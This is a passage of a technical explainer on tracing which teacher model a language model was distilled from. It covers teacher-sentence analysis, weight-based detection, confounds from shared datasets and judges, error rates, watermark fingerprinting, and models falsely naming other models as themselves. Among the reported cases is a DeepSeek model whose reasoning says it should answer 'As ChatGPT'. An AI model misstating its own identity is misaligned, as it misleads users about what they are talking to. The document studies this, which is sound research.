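| Shared | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | all three are close |
| Teacher | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.78 | the teacher's is well above the original student's |
| Student | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 | the original student's is well above the teacher's |
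| Boosted | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | teacher and original student are close, but distillation changed the probability |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two small students of R1 and to LIMO-v2, which had learned from several teachers. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences on average.

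The boosted sentences show that distillation also strengthens habits the student already shared with its teacher. The drop in loss that Rawat and colleagues measure may therefore come partly from strengthening these habits. Other candidate teachers may share them too, which is a reason to compare candidates instead of treating any drop in loss as evidence that one of them was the teacher.

A sentence is labeled a teacher sentence when the chosen teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does. Another capable reasoning model might do the same, so finding these sentences does not identify the teacher either. The method also needs probabilities from the teacher, which rules out most closed models. Rawat and colleagues need only the teacher's text because they score the teacher's replies under the student.

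Both R1 students used teacher sentences more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This could mean that imitating the teacher helps, or that the students find it easier to follow the teacher's pattern on questions they can already solve. Liu and colleagues tested the first explanation by choosing training replies that contained as many teacher sentences as possible. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with choosing replies at random. In one of these experiments, they also checked the student's later answers and found more teacher sentences in them. A developer who selects data this way to improve performance might make the teacher easier to trace.

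### Using the student's weights to choose the questions

Rawat and colleagues choose their prompts without using information from the student. With the student's weights, an investigator could design inputs that are more likely to reveal its teacher. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this for models that classify or generate images in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. Their method requires the student's weights and the ability to query each candidate teacher, but not the training data or an earlier version of the student.

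For image classifiers, they train a generator to produce artificial images that the student classifies with high confidence. The images must also match statistics that the student's network stores about its training images. They then give the images to the student and every candidate, and pick the candidate whose class probabilities are closest to the student's.

With 100 artificial images, this method identified the teacher 87% of the time among four candidates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and 75% of the time among three candidates on the larger ImageNet collection. On CIFAR-10, five artificial images gave 82% accuracy, compared with 58% for five real training images. With 100 images, the real ones did better, at 95%. Artificial images therefore help most when the investigator can make only a few queries.

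Shi and colleagues tested ten public text-to-image models by giving student and teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then comparing the pictures they produced. With 50 pictures, they identified every teacher. But some of these students are pruned versions of their teachers, so part of the resemblance may come from weights they kept. Many commercial services would also not let an investigator set the starting noise.

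*Mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, offer another way to use the weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) compares which experts specialise in which inputs and which ones work together, on the theory that distillation passes on these patterns too. It reports better detection than methods based on text similarity or identity claims. When a model is closed, the researchers train a small mixture-of-experts model on its outputs and examine that model's experts instead, so their only evidence about the closed model is still its outputs.

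Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work, but one of their experiments is relevant to any student with mixed training. They trained image classifiers partly to match a teacher and partly to predict the correct labels, and varied the balance between the two. When matching the teacher counted for less than half of the training objective, a student could be as close to an independently trained network with the same architecture as the student as it was to its teacher, and the method failed.

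## How often attributions are wrong

Two models can resemble each other even if neither was trained on the other's text, and a student model can lose its resemblance to its teacher. Investigators can therefore name the wrong teacher or miss the right one. Researchers know only roughly how often either error happens, and most of their evidence comes from small student models they trained for the purpose.

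### How models grow alike without distillation

Part of any resemblance between models' answers comes from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues argued that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes with long identical passages. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this baseline is too low, since answers to unrelated prompts share neither topic nor vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found median similarities of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and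 colleagues used for convergence. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

Comparing several candidates on the same prompts controls for similarity that comes from the question, but not for similarity that comes from ideas nearly all models share. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have long used this metaphor, so every model could have learned it from human writing, and finding it in two models is no evidence that they are related.

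Public datasets are a more specific cause of resemblance. Developers often post-train on published collections of prompts and model-written answers, and these collections contain data from one another. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the sources of 83 widely used post-training datasets from their documentation. The search led to 430 datasets connected by 971 links. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, includes OpenR1-Math-220k and also a larger dataset that already contains it. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also describes data written from scratch as scarce. Two developers who choose datasets with different names may therefore be training on the same model's answers.

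Suppose models A and B have both trained on a public set of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the candidate pool contains B but not R1. A's text will probably resemble B's more than any other candidate's. Comparing A with its earlier version will probably also point to B, because training on R1's answers made text like B's more probable. With either method, an investigator could wrongly conclude that A was trained on B's output. If the pool includes R1, the comparison can correctly identify it, but this does not establish that A's developer ever queried R1. Attributions of mathematics models seem especially prone to these problems. In Li and colleagues' graph, mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 generations, compared with 1.05 for general ones, and much of the testing of detection methods has used mathematics.

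Developers also share teachers and ancestors. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a program called ModSleuth that reads the papers, model cards and code of a release, lists the models and datasets behind it, and repeats the search for each of those. They applied it to four well-documented releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3) and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the evidence for each link. A few models kept turning up as generators, filters, rewriters or judges of training data, led by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 70 uses and DeepSeek-R1 with 43. Of 1,654 verified links, only 28 were inherited weights, while 350 were operations on training data such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. The counts cover only what developers disclosed, so the real numbers are probably higher. (Two of the three authors are affiliated with the Allen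 Institute for AI, which made Olmo 3 and DR Tulu.)

Methods that compare finished models, such as phrase profiles and family trees, give misleading results when two models share an ancestor. Comparing a model with its earlier version filters out most inherited habits, but not the effect of a teacher model that both developers used later.

Even the developers may not know about such a teacher. DR Tulu's main paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix also mentions data from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that some of the dependencies they found were unknown to the models' own developers.

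Shared vendors could have a similar effect, but public evidence is lacking. Companies buy answers and ratings from outside firms, and two customers of one firm might receive work by the same people under similar guidelines. This would make text comparisons misleading, and probably also comparisons with an earlier version, because the vendor's style would enter during post-training. ModSleuth does not cover vendors of human-written data. Paid human writing can also contain model text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who used ChatGPT to do their tasks. A developer who paid for human answers could therefore train a model on ChatGPT's output by accident.

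Reward training can make models alike without any shared text if related models judge their answers. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B judged some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, and that the model that scored Nemotron 3 Super's answers was itself built on a larger Qwen3 model. Olmo and Nemotron may both have moved towards what Qwen models prefer. Comparing a model with an earlier version is the method most exposed to this problem, because it picks up every change since that version, whatever the cause. It could identify Qwen as the teacher even if Qwen had only scored the answers. This is an inference from how the method works, since the graphs record which models judged which others but not how the judging changed their style.

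### What hides a real teacher

An attribution test can miss every teacher when a model learned from several. Nemotron-PrismMath, a dataset behind Nemotron 3 Super, contains problems and solutions by three models. The test by Rawat and colleagues detects distillation only when the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates reaches a threshold of 0.067, and two equally important teachers would have nearly equal scores. If they scored 0.30 and 0.28, the test would find no distillation, even though the model had learned from both.

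Rewriting training data is common, and it replaces much of the wording that attribution methods rely on. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to transform code for its training data. Paraphrasing caused Armstrong's classifier to err about half the time, and a student model trained on paraphrases might pick up the rewriter's habits instead of the original author's.

A model can also influence another without writing any of the other's training data. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that was itself trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B. Llama's ratings therefore helped determine SmolLM3's training data, but no method that looks for Llama's style could detect this, because Llama didn't write the pages.

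Later training can also hide a teacher model, although Jang and colleagues found that it does not always. A developer could use any of these methods to hide a teacher deliberately, and many developers use several of them for ordinary reasons.

### What a positive result is worth

Rawat and colleagues' results give rough rates for these errors. Their full test detected 13 of 19 true teachers. When the true teacher was missing from the pool and none of its students had helped to set the threshold, the test produced a wrong attribution in 5 of 19 cases. An investigation of a commercial model may also leave out the true teacher, because nobody thought to include it.

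The *likelihood ratio* is the rate of positive results when the teacher is in the pool, divided by the rate when it is missing:

(13/19) / (5/19) = 2.6

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose an investigator knows that a developer distilled some other model, and thinks there is a 30% chance that this model is in the pool. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A positive result raises them to 0.43 × 2.6, or about 1.11, a probability of about 53%. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 such students.

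| | Test picks a teacher | Test picks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True teacher in the pool | 205 | 95 | 300 |
| True teacher missing | 184 | 516 | 700 |

Of the 389 students for which the test picks a teacher, it picks correctly for 205. A positive result would raise a starting probability of 70% to about 86%, but it would raise one of 10% to only 22%. A negative result is not conclusive either, because the test misses almost a third of the true teachers. It lowers a starting probability of 30% to about 16%.

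The ratio of 2.6 is uncertain because it comes from only 19 cases. An observed error rate of 5 in 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 51%. If the detection rate stays at 13 in 19, the investigator who started at 30% could end anywhere between 36% and 76%. Results also differ widely between teachers. Four of the five errors involved the six students of gpt-oss-120b. The test also detected the true teacher of all six, so the ratio for these students is 1.5, and a positive result would raise 30% to only 39%.

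With a threshold set using other students of the same teacher, the test made no wrong calls in 19 trials, but this does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of 19 trials without an error is

(1 − p)¹⁹

The chance of seeing no errors in 19 trials falls to 5% when the true error rate is 14.6%, so at the usual 95% level the data are consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, a positive result would raise the investigator's initial probability from 30% to about two thirds. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without an error. These calculations also treat the trials as independent, although the 19 students came from only four base models and three teachers.

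All these figures describe students that had a teacher, and each of the five errors was an attribution to the wrong one. Rawat and colleagues did not run the test on models whose developers had distilled nothing, so the figures do not measure how often it would lead to a false accusation against such a developer. That rate could be lower than 5 in 19 if no candidate stands out when there was no teacher, or higher if ordinary post-training happens to bring a model closer to one of the candidates.

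In their separate test for unusual characters, three of the nine comparison models had a gap significantly above zero, which suggests that ordinary training can have such an effect. Models released before any of the candidates would make a cleaner control group because they cannot have learned from the candidates.

### Marks that a teacher's owner plants

With the methods discussed so far, researchers have to estimate the false-alarm rate from test models, and the estimate may not hold for other models. A teacher model's owner who plants a mark in its outputs can instead set the false-alarm rate in advance.

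The best-known watermarking scheme, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, uses a secret key. Before each token, a function combines the key with the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, for example half, as the *green list*. The owner's software raises the probability of every token on the list. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so no single word becomes suspiciously common. A student model trained on the text also learns to favor green tokens, but less strongly.

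To test a suspect model, the owner counts how many of its tokens are green. If the suspect never trained on marked text, its choices are unrelated to the key, and each token has a 50% chance of being green. In 10,000 tokens, the owner would then expect about 5,000 green ones, and 5,200 or more would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. In 1,000 tokens, the same share (520 or more) would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the owner needs a large sample to detect a slight preference for green tokens.

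Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simpler formula that errs on the side of caution:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the share that are green, and γ is the share expected by chance. For 5,200 green tokens in 10,000, the formula gives exp(−8), or about 0.0003. An owner who accuses only when p is below 0.001 will wrongly accuse at most one unmarked model in 1,000 on average.

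This limit does not depend on the suspect model's style, ancestors or ability, because the randomness comes from the key. There is no reason to expect two models to favor the tokens that one company's key happened to select just because they share a reward model or a base. Shared datasets are a partial exception. If someone publishes marked text and a developer trains on it, the test can correctly detect the mark even if the developer never used the teacher. The mark is evidence that the model trained on marked text, but it doesn't show who collected that text.

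The guarantee also depends on how the owner runs the test. The owner usually prompts the suspect with marked text to bring out habits learned in training, but the suspect may copy green phrases from the prompt, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns. Sander and colleagues queried models as an ordinary customer would. When they did not exclude token sequences that also appeared in the prompt, the average p-value for models without any marked training was below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded these sequences, it was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5. The owner must also fix the key before looking at the suspect, because someone who tried 1,000 keys could expect about one of them to give a p-value below 0.001 by chance.

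### How well marks survive training

Sander and colleagues tested whether a student model picks up a watermark that its developer did not know about. They had a watermarked version of Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, mixed these in varying proportions with unmarked ones, and trained Llama 1 on the mixtures. With access to the student's weights, they detected the watermark at p < 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training data carried it, even using texts the student had not seen. Without the weights, they needed at least 10% watermarked data and about 10,000 queries. The student's benchmark scores changed little, so its developer would have had no obvious reason to suspect a watermark.

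*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses watermarks to find out whether a model has trained on test questions. It explains that the trace is stronger the more closely a model fits the watermarked data. Sander and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened a watermark's trace but did not remove it.

The older scheme raises every green token equally, including unlikely ones that make the text worse. Xu and colleagues, who include two of the scheme's inventors, instead choose the changes that should teach a student the most. They do not know which student someone will train, so they use a small *proxy* model in its place. For each token v they compute

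Δ(v) = q(v) × [g(v) − G]

where q(v) is the proxy's probability for the token, g(v) is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is not, and G is the total probability of all green tokens. The owner multiplies Δ by a strength setting and uses the result to adjust the teacher's probabilities. In this invented example, a review begins "The film was" and G is 0.60.

| Next token | Probability under the proxy | Green? | Older scheme | Antidistillation fingerprinting |
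|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | yes | +1 | +0.20 |
| excellent | 0.30 | no | 0 | −0.18 |
| superb | 0.10 | yes | +1 | +0.04 |
| dull | 0.10 | no | 0 | −0.06 |

The older scheme favours "superb" as much as "great". The new one mostly shifts probability from "excellent" to "great". Both of these words are natural continuations, so the quality of the text should drop less for the same effect on the student.

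Xu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher. They compared 100 students trained on marked text with 100 trained on unmarked text. In the most realistic setting, they had only the students' text, did not know the training data, and used a proxy from a different model family than the students. The new method detected 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the older scheme, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by a similar amount.

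Finding no false alarms among 100 students would, on its own, be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%. Even at 3%, a positive result would raise a 30% suspicion to about 89%, compared with 53% using Rawat and colleagues' figures. But the researchers chose the threshold for this comparison by looking at the results, and an owner who fixes a strict p-value beforehand may detect fewer students. The researchers also checked the formula and found that, at every threshold, the share of unmarked students with a p-value below it stayed within the guaranteed limit.

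However, the teacher solved 67% of the problems in this experiment with the stronger mark, compared with about 80% with a weaker one. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the replies to accounts they suspect of collecting training data. A student would then probably learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked replies, and both schemes became less sensitive as the marked share fell. If an owner failed to spot a suspicious account, all replies to that account would be unmarked.

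Marks cannot settle questions about models trained before marking began. Text that a teacher wrote without a key does not favor the green tokens of any key, including one chosen later. If a company had not marked its replies when a rival collected them, the test would find about 50% green tokens in the output of the rival's model, whether it had trained on millions of those replies or on none. Developers can also still train new models on unmarked replies already in public datasets.

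## When a model gives another model's name

A model's *identity claim* is its statement of its own name or maker. False identity claims are common, even among models that nobody suspects of distillation. Identity claims are therefore unreliable evidence of lineage, though they seem to be the most direct, since anyone can get one by asking.

In March 2026, *Some models don’t identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models. Each model received 56 queries based on 32 short prompts in English and Chinese, with no other instructions. Some prompts asked for the model's name or maker, and others were only greetings. At least once, 36 models named a different model, though the write-up also gives the number as 38, which agrees with its count of 64 consistent models. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale made false claims most often, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, which usually claimed to be Claude.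 Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT or named DeepSeek as its maker only when asked in Chinese.

The survey also counted claims in a model's written-out reasoning, which users may never see. It reached the models through an intermediary. Most conversations were a single question, so the survey shows little about longer ones. "At least once" is also a low threshold. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 queries, and a 96% chance in 320.

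A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, sent 320 queries to each of 190 models, using eight questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, so a minority of models made most of the false claims. Wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese.

The wording of the question also affects how often models misstate their identity. *STEMMA* (2026) tested prompts designed to make them do so, and some succeeded much more often than others. When models claimed another company as their maker, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Distillation and web text could each explain this, since developers often distill from these companies' models and people write about them a great deal.

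Models that reason before answering may be better at naming themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed unsure what they were. But reasoning does not prevent false claims. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which had the highest rate of false claims in the March survey, wrote in its reasoning that it should answer "As ChatGPT".

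### Greenblatt's probes of Kimi K3

Because false claims are so common, an investigator needs to know how often other models make the same claim. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this comparison for Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, the Qwen and GPT models he used as controls never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. Commentators said K3 did so in 7 of 48, or about 15%, and noted that a DeepSeek model had also claimed to be Claude.

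The controls made no false claims in 48 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. This result makes it unlikely that all recent models call themselves Claude as often as K3 did. However, most of K3's seven claims came from a single phrasing of the question, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and a different set of questions could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

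Greenblatt also used *prefill*, which means writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which developers use to select a Claude version. The real Claude models do not produce these identifiers when asked about themselves. Some commentators concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on logs of developers' requests to Claude, because ordinary conversations would not contain these identifiers.

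Such logs are one possible source, but the identifiers are also public, and K3 could have learned them during pretraining from code that developers published. It is also unsurprising that a Claude model cannot give its own identifier, since most of its training data predates the identifier, while any company's later model could have it in its training data.

Public code contains the identifiers of other companies' models too, yet commentators said that K3 reproduced only Claude's. This is some evidence for a source specific to Claude. But Moonshot may have trained K3 not to claim to be an OpenAI model. Greenblatt found that OpenAI appeared in K3's reasoning as a maker to avoid naming three times as often as Anthropic did. If Moonshot suppressed one company's name more thoroughly than the other's, the names that still appear are a biased sample of what K3 learned. Greenblatt also found that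 K3 described its values in language like Claude's, but its reasoning style was closer to that of OpenAI's reasoning models.

### Where a wrong name can come from

A language model has no record to consult of who trained it. It produces a name the same way it produces any other word. The March survey asked some models how they would respond if told their claimed identity was wrong. Kimi K2.5 answered in one run that it would be sceptical, and in another that it would have to take the correction seriously because it could not inspect its own weights. Qwen3.5 Plus immediately withdrew its claim to be a Google model.

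A student model can learn the wrong name by training on a teacher's replies that contain it, such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic". But a developer can remove most such replies with a simple search, or replace "Claude" with its own model's name. A student that still gives the teacher's name would therefore suggest careless filtering as well as distillation.

A student that copied a teacher's replies should name that teacher repeatedly. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found this pattern in Kimi K2, a later version of K2, and K2.5, where 95% to 100% of the wrong names were Claude. By contrast, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but claimed more than a dozen identities, none of which accounted for half of its claims. It seems to have no settled identity, and its answers give no reason to suspect one teacher over another.

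A consistent claim can also come from ordinary web text, which now contains many conversations with named assistants and discussions of them. A commenter on the March survey reports that some models trained on text from before 2022 and fine-tuned without information about their identity claim to be Siri or Alexa. The models had learned to act as assistants, and these were the names assistants had in their training data, so the result did not require distilling Siri.

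ChatGPT has since become the most prominent such name. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. The OLMo-3-32B base model identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers to identity questions. Other models wrote some of its pretraining text, so this result does not test a model trained only on human writing. But it shows that a model can learn to identify itself as another model before its developer fine-tunes it on any teacher's answers.

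Web text could also explain why the name a model claims depends on the language of the prompt. An assistant that writes in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek than one that writes in English, so a Chinese prompt may make the name DeepSeek more probable. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Perhaps companies train a model to give its own name mainly in the languages of their most important markets, so associations from the web remain stronger in other languages.

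The name a model gives probably depends on more than how often that name occurs on the web. The same survey used leading questions such as "Are you Claude?", and almost no models accepted Llama as their identity, even though Llama is among the most widely discussed open models. People may mostly write about Llama as software to download and modify, and less often quote it introducing itself.

Some wrong names may be errors with no specific source. Lee and colleagues list hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements, as another cause of inconsistent identity claims. For instance, Qwen3 Coder Flash claimed to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave that model's release date as April 2024, about two months too early.

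The software that runs a model can also affect which name it gives. *Who do LLMs self identify as* compared several hosts of Claude Opus 4.8 that showed no sign of adding hidden instructions. The rate of wrong names was similar on Anthropic's and Amazon's services, but significantly higher on Google's. Since all three were supposed to be running the same model, its training alone can't explain the difference.

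### A name learned from style

A student may learn to give its teacher's name even from text that never mentions it. In July 2026, Ziqian Zhong tested this with 1,000 everyday prompts from No Robots, a public collection of prompts with human-written answers. He excluded prompts that involved playing a chatbot and had several teachers answer the rest. He then removed any example that mentioned an AI model, a company or related information, and fine-tuned students on what remained using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

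For comparison, Zhong also trained each student on the human answers to the prompts. He then asked every student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and had another model classify the answers. These were the results for OLMo-3-32B.

| Claimed identity | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After answers by that family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% (GPT-4o) |
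| Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% (Sonnet 4), 54.0% (Sonnet 5) |

Training on the human answers increased GPT claims by about 20 percentage points, partly because the student named a model more often, in 62.5% of its answers instead of 50%. GPT's share of the names also rose, from 51% to 73%. A developer who fine-tunes a model only on human-written answers could end up with one that often claims to be ChatGPT.

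Compared with the human answers, GPT-4o's answers added another 25 points to the GPT claims, and Sonnet 4's answers added 50 points to the Claude claims. Zhong's explanation is that the student had already learned from web text what each assistant's writing looks like and what name goes with it. Training it to write like Claude would then also make the name Claude more probable. (The effect resembles *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait.)

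If this is right, a student should learn only names that its pretraining data already connects with a style. Zhong tested nine base models and found a stronger effect in those with more recent training data. GPT-4o's answers made every model claim to be GPT more often, except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. Claude's answers increased claims to be Claude only in the more recent models, and Gemini's answers increased claims to be Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which are among the newest. The models also differ in other ways, and larger ones tended to show stronger effects than smaller ones of the same generation. But size is unlikely to explain why the effect appears first for GPT, then for Claude and then for Gemini as training data becomes more recent.

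The versions that students named also suggest that the names came from the web. Most students named an older, better-known model from their teacher's family instead of the teacher itself. For example, one Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the named version which version taught the student. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 also generally had weaker effects than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, probably because their style differs more from the GPT and Claude text in the students' pretraining data.

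To separate style from content, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in the broken English of a cartoon caveman and remove their formatting. He then repeated the training, using the rewritten answers, on three assistant models that had strongly adopted Claude's name. The effect disappeared almost entirely in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of claiming to be Claude rose by 28 points, compared with 66 points when it was trained on the original answers.

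The result suggests that style matters most, but the rewriting changed more than style. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final text, and it may have removed content typical of Claude when it shortened the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 still associated the answers with Claude to some extent, although they hardly sounded like it, so for this model some of the association must come from content or from details that the rewriting kept.

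Zhong also tested ten models that had already been trained as assistants, and the effects varied widely. The rate at which Qwen3.5-397B-A17B claimed to be Claude rose to 40.3% after Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 4.0% after human ones. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models only became more likely to claim to be GPT. Of the ten models, only some Chinese ones showed strong effects from Claude's and Gemini's answers.

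Those models may adopt Claude's name so easily because they had already trained on its answers, or the resistant models may have had more training on their own names. Post-training can make a model resist a new name. The base versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B showed much larger effects than their assistant versions. Zhong does not know whether his method could detect earlier distillation. He also trained each combination of student and teacher only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

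### When one teacher imitates another

Zhong's experiment doesn't show whether the student learns the name from the style or from something else about the model that wrote the answers. In August 2026, other researchers separated these possibilities by having each teacher imitate the others. The teachers were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, the instructions named the model to imitate. In the other, they gave three of its answers as examples without naming it. The researchers removed explicit references to any model's identity from the resulting answers.

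They fine-tuned three students (DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) on 1,000 answers at a time. Combining the three students with six pairs of writer and imitated model and two kinds of instruction gave 36 fine-tunes. To measure style, they trained a classifier on the teachers' ordinary answers. It correctly identified the writer of new answers 82.1% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

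| Change | Compared with | Average, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' writing towards the imitated model | the same teacher's ordinary answers | +13.7 |
| Students' writing towards the imitated model | students of those ordinary answers | +10.6 |
| Students' claims to be the imitated model | students of those ordinary answers | +0.3 |
| Students' claims to be the actual writer | students of human answers | +17.7 |

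The first two rows show changes in the classifier's score for the imitated model, and the last two show how often students claim an identity. For example, when Gemini imitated Claude, students generally wrote somewhat more like Claude but were no more likely to call themselves Claude. Across the 36 fine-tunes, a larger shift in writing did not predict a larger shift in identity claims.

This complicates the idea that a student that writes like Claude will call itself Claude. The researchers suggest that the writer may leave a subtler fingerprint that survives imitation and that the students associate with the writer's name, but they did not identify one.

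A simpler explanation is that the imitations were not close enough. In 35 of the 36 fine-tunes, the classifier scored the student's writing higher for the actual writer than for the imitated model. If a student gives the name of whichever model its style resembles most, a shift of 10.6 points would rarely change the name. The experiment thus shows that a partial change of style does not bring a proportional change of name, but leaves open what would happen with a near-perfect imitation.

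The 17.7-point figure also needs care because training on the human-written control answers changed the models' behavior too. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave their own names very consistently. Training on human answers greatly reduced this consistency, and training on model-written answers reduced it less. As an invented example, suppose gpt-oss-120b says it is GPT 90% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after training on human answers and 75% after training on GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's answers would seem to add 25 points compared with the human control, but the model would have learned nothing new about its identity and only forgotten less.

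The researchers therefore consider the comparison with the same teacher's ordinary answers more reliable, because it changes only the instruction to imitate. This comparison produced the 0.3-point figure, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to +2.2. On average, imitation had little or no effect on which identity the students claimed.

The researchers trained most combinations only once, so chance could have affected individual results. They trained each student two more times on the combination with the strongest imitation, in which Gemini imitated GPT from examples. Over all three runs, the students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change within the range of chance. At least for this combination, the separation between style and name was not due to chance in a single run.

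DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, as in the caveman test. When it trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude, its claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points if Gemini's instructions had named Claude, and by 15.9 points if they had only given examples. Its writing moved towards Claude more in the second case, so the change in style does not explain the change in name. The researchers suspect that Gemini reproduced something about how Claude handles requests and that DeepSeek-V3.1 is unusually sensitive to it, but this is a guess based on few runs.

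### What an identity claim is worth

An identity claim is stronger evidence that a model learned from the named teacher if the model would rarely make that claim otherwise. In Zhong's results for OLMo-3-32B, a GPT claim was only about 1.5 times as likely after training on GPT-4o's answers as after training on human ones (70.5% against 45.5%). A Claude claim was about 19 times as likely after training on Sonnet 4's answers as after training on human ones (52.8% against 2.8%). If an investigator initially saw a 30% chance that a model was trained on the teacher's answers rather than human ones, one GPT claim would raise that estimate to about 40%, and one Claude claim would raise it to about 89%.

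These ratios apply only to OLMo-3-32B under Zhong's conditions. Web text by and about Claude has become more common since OLMo 3's developers collected their data, so a newer model might call itself Claude much more often without any distillation. If it did so 20% of the time, the ratio would fall from 19 to 2.6, and the same claim would raise a 30% suspicion of distillation to only 53%. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's rate would have been without Claude's answers. Other companies' models are poor controls because those companies used different data and trained their models differently to give their own names.

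Forty answers of "Claude" to the same question show that the model has a habit, but all forty may come from the same web text. Claims across many phrasings and languages are better evidence that the habit is general. A sudden increase in such claims between two versions that share a base model would be more informative, since it would point to a change in post-training. Even then, the cause could be as small as 1,000 everyday answers that never mention Claude, perhaps from a public dataset.

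A model's failure to give another model's name is weaker evidence about its lineage than a false name would be. Microsoft built Phi-4 partly on text by GPT models, yet when Lee and colleagues tried to provoke identity inconsistencies in a set of models, Phi-4 did not show the most. They infer that Microsoft had carefully selected the data about the model's identity. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to do this, because customers expect a product to give its own name. A developer who distilled another model can use the same training to make the new model give the right name, without removing anything else it learned from its teacher.

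## Whether values and behaviour are inherited along with style

A similar writing style is not enough to show that a student model holds its teacher's values and cultural assumptions, though people often draw that conclusion. The conclusion assumes that the student's developer distilled it from the teacher, and that distillation passed on values as well as style. The first assumption is uncertain for the reasons already given. The second needs its own evidence, even when the developer admits to the distillation, because a student could learn its teacher's phrasing and still answer political questions as it did before distillation.

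"Values" here means what researchers can observe in a model's choices, such as which survey option it picks, whether it lies for a reward, or whether it accepts a risk to people to meet a business target.

### Telling a model that it is Claude

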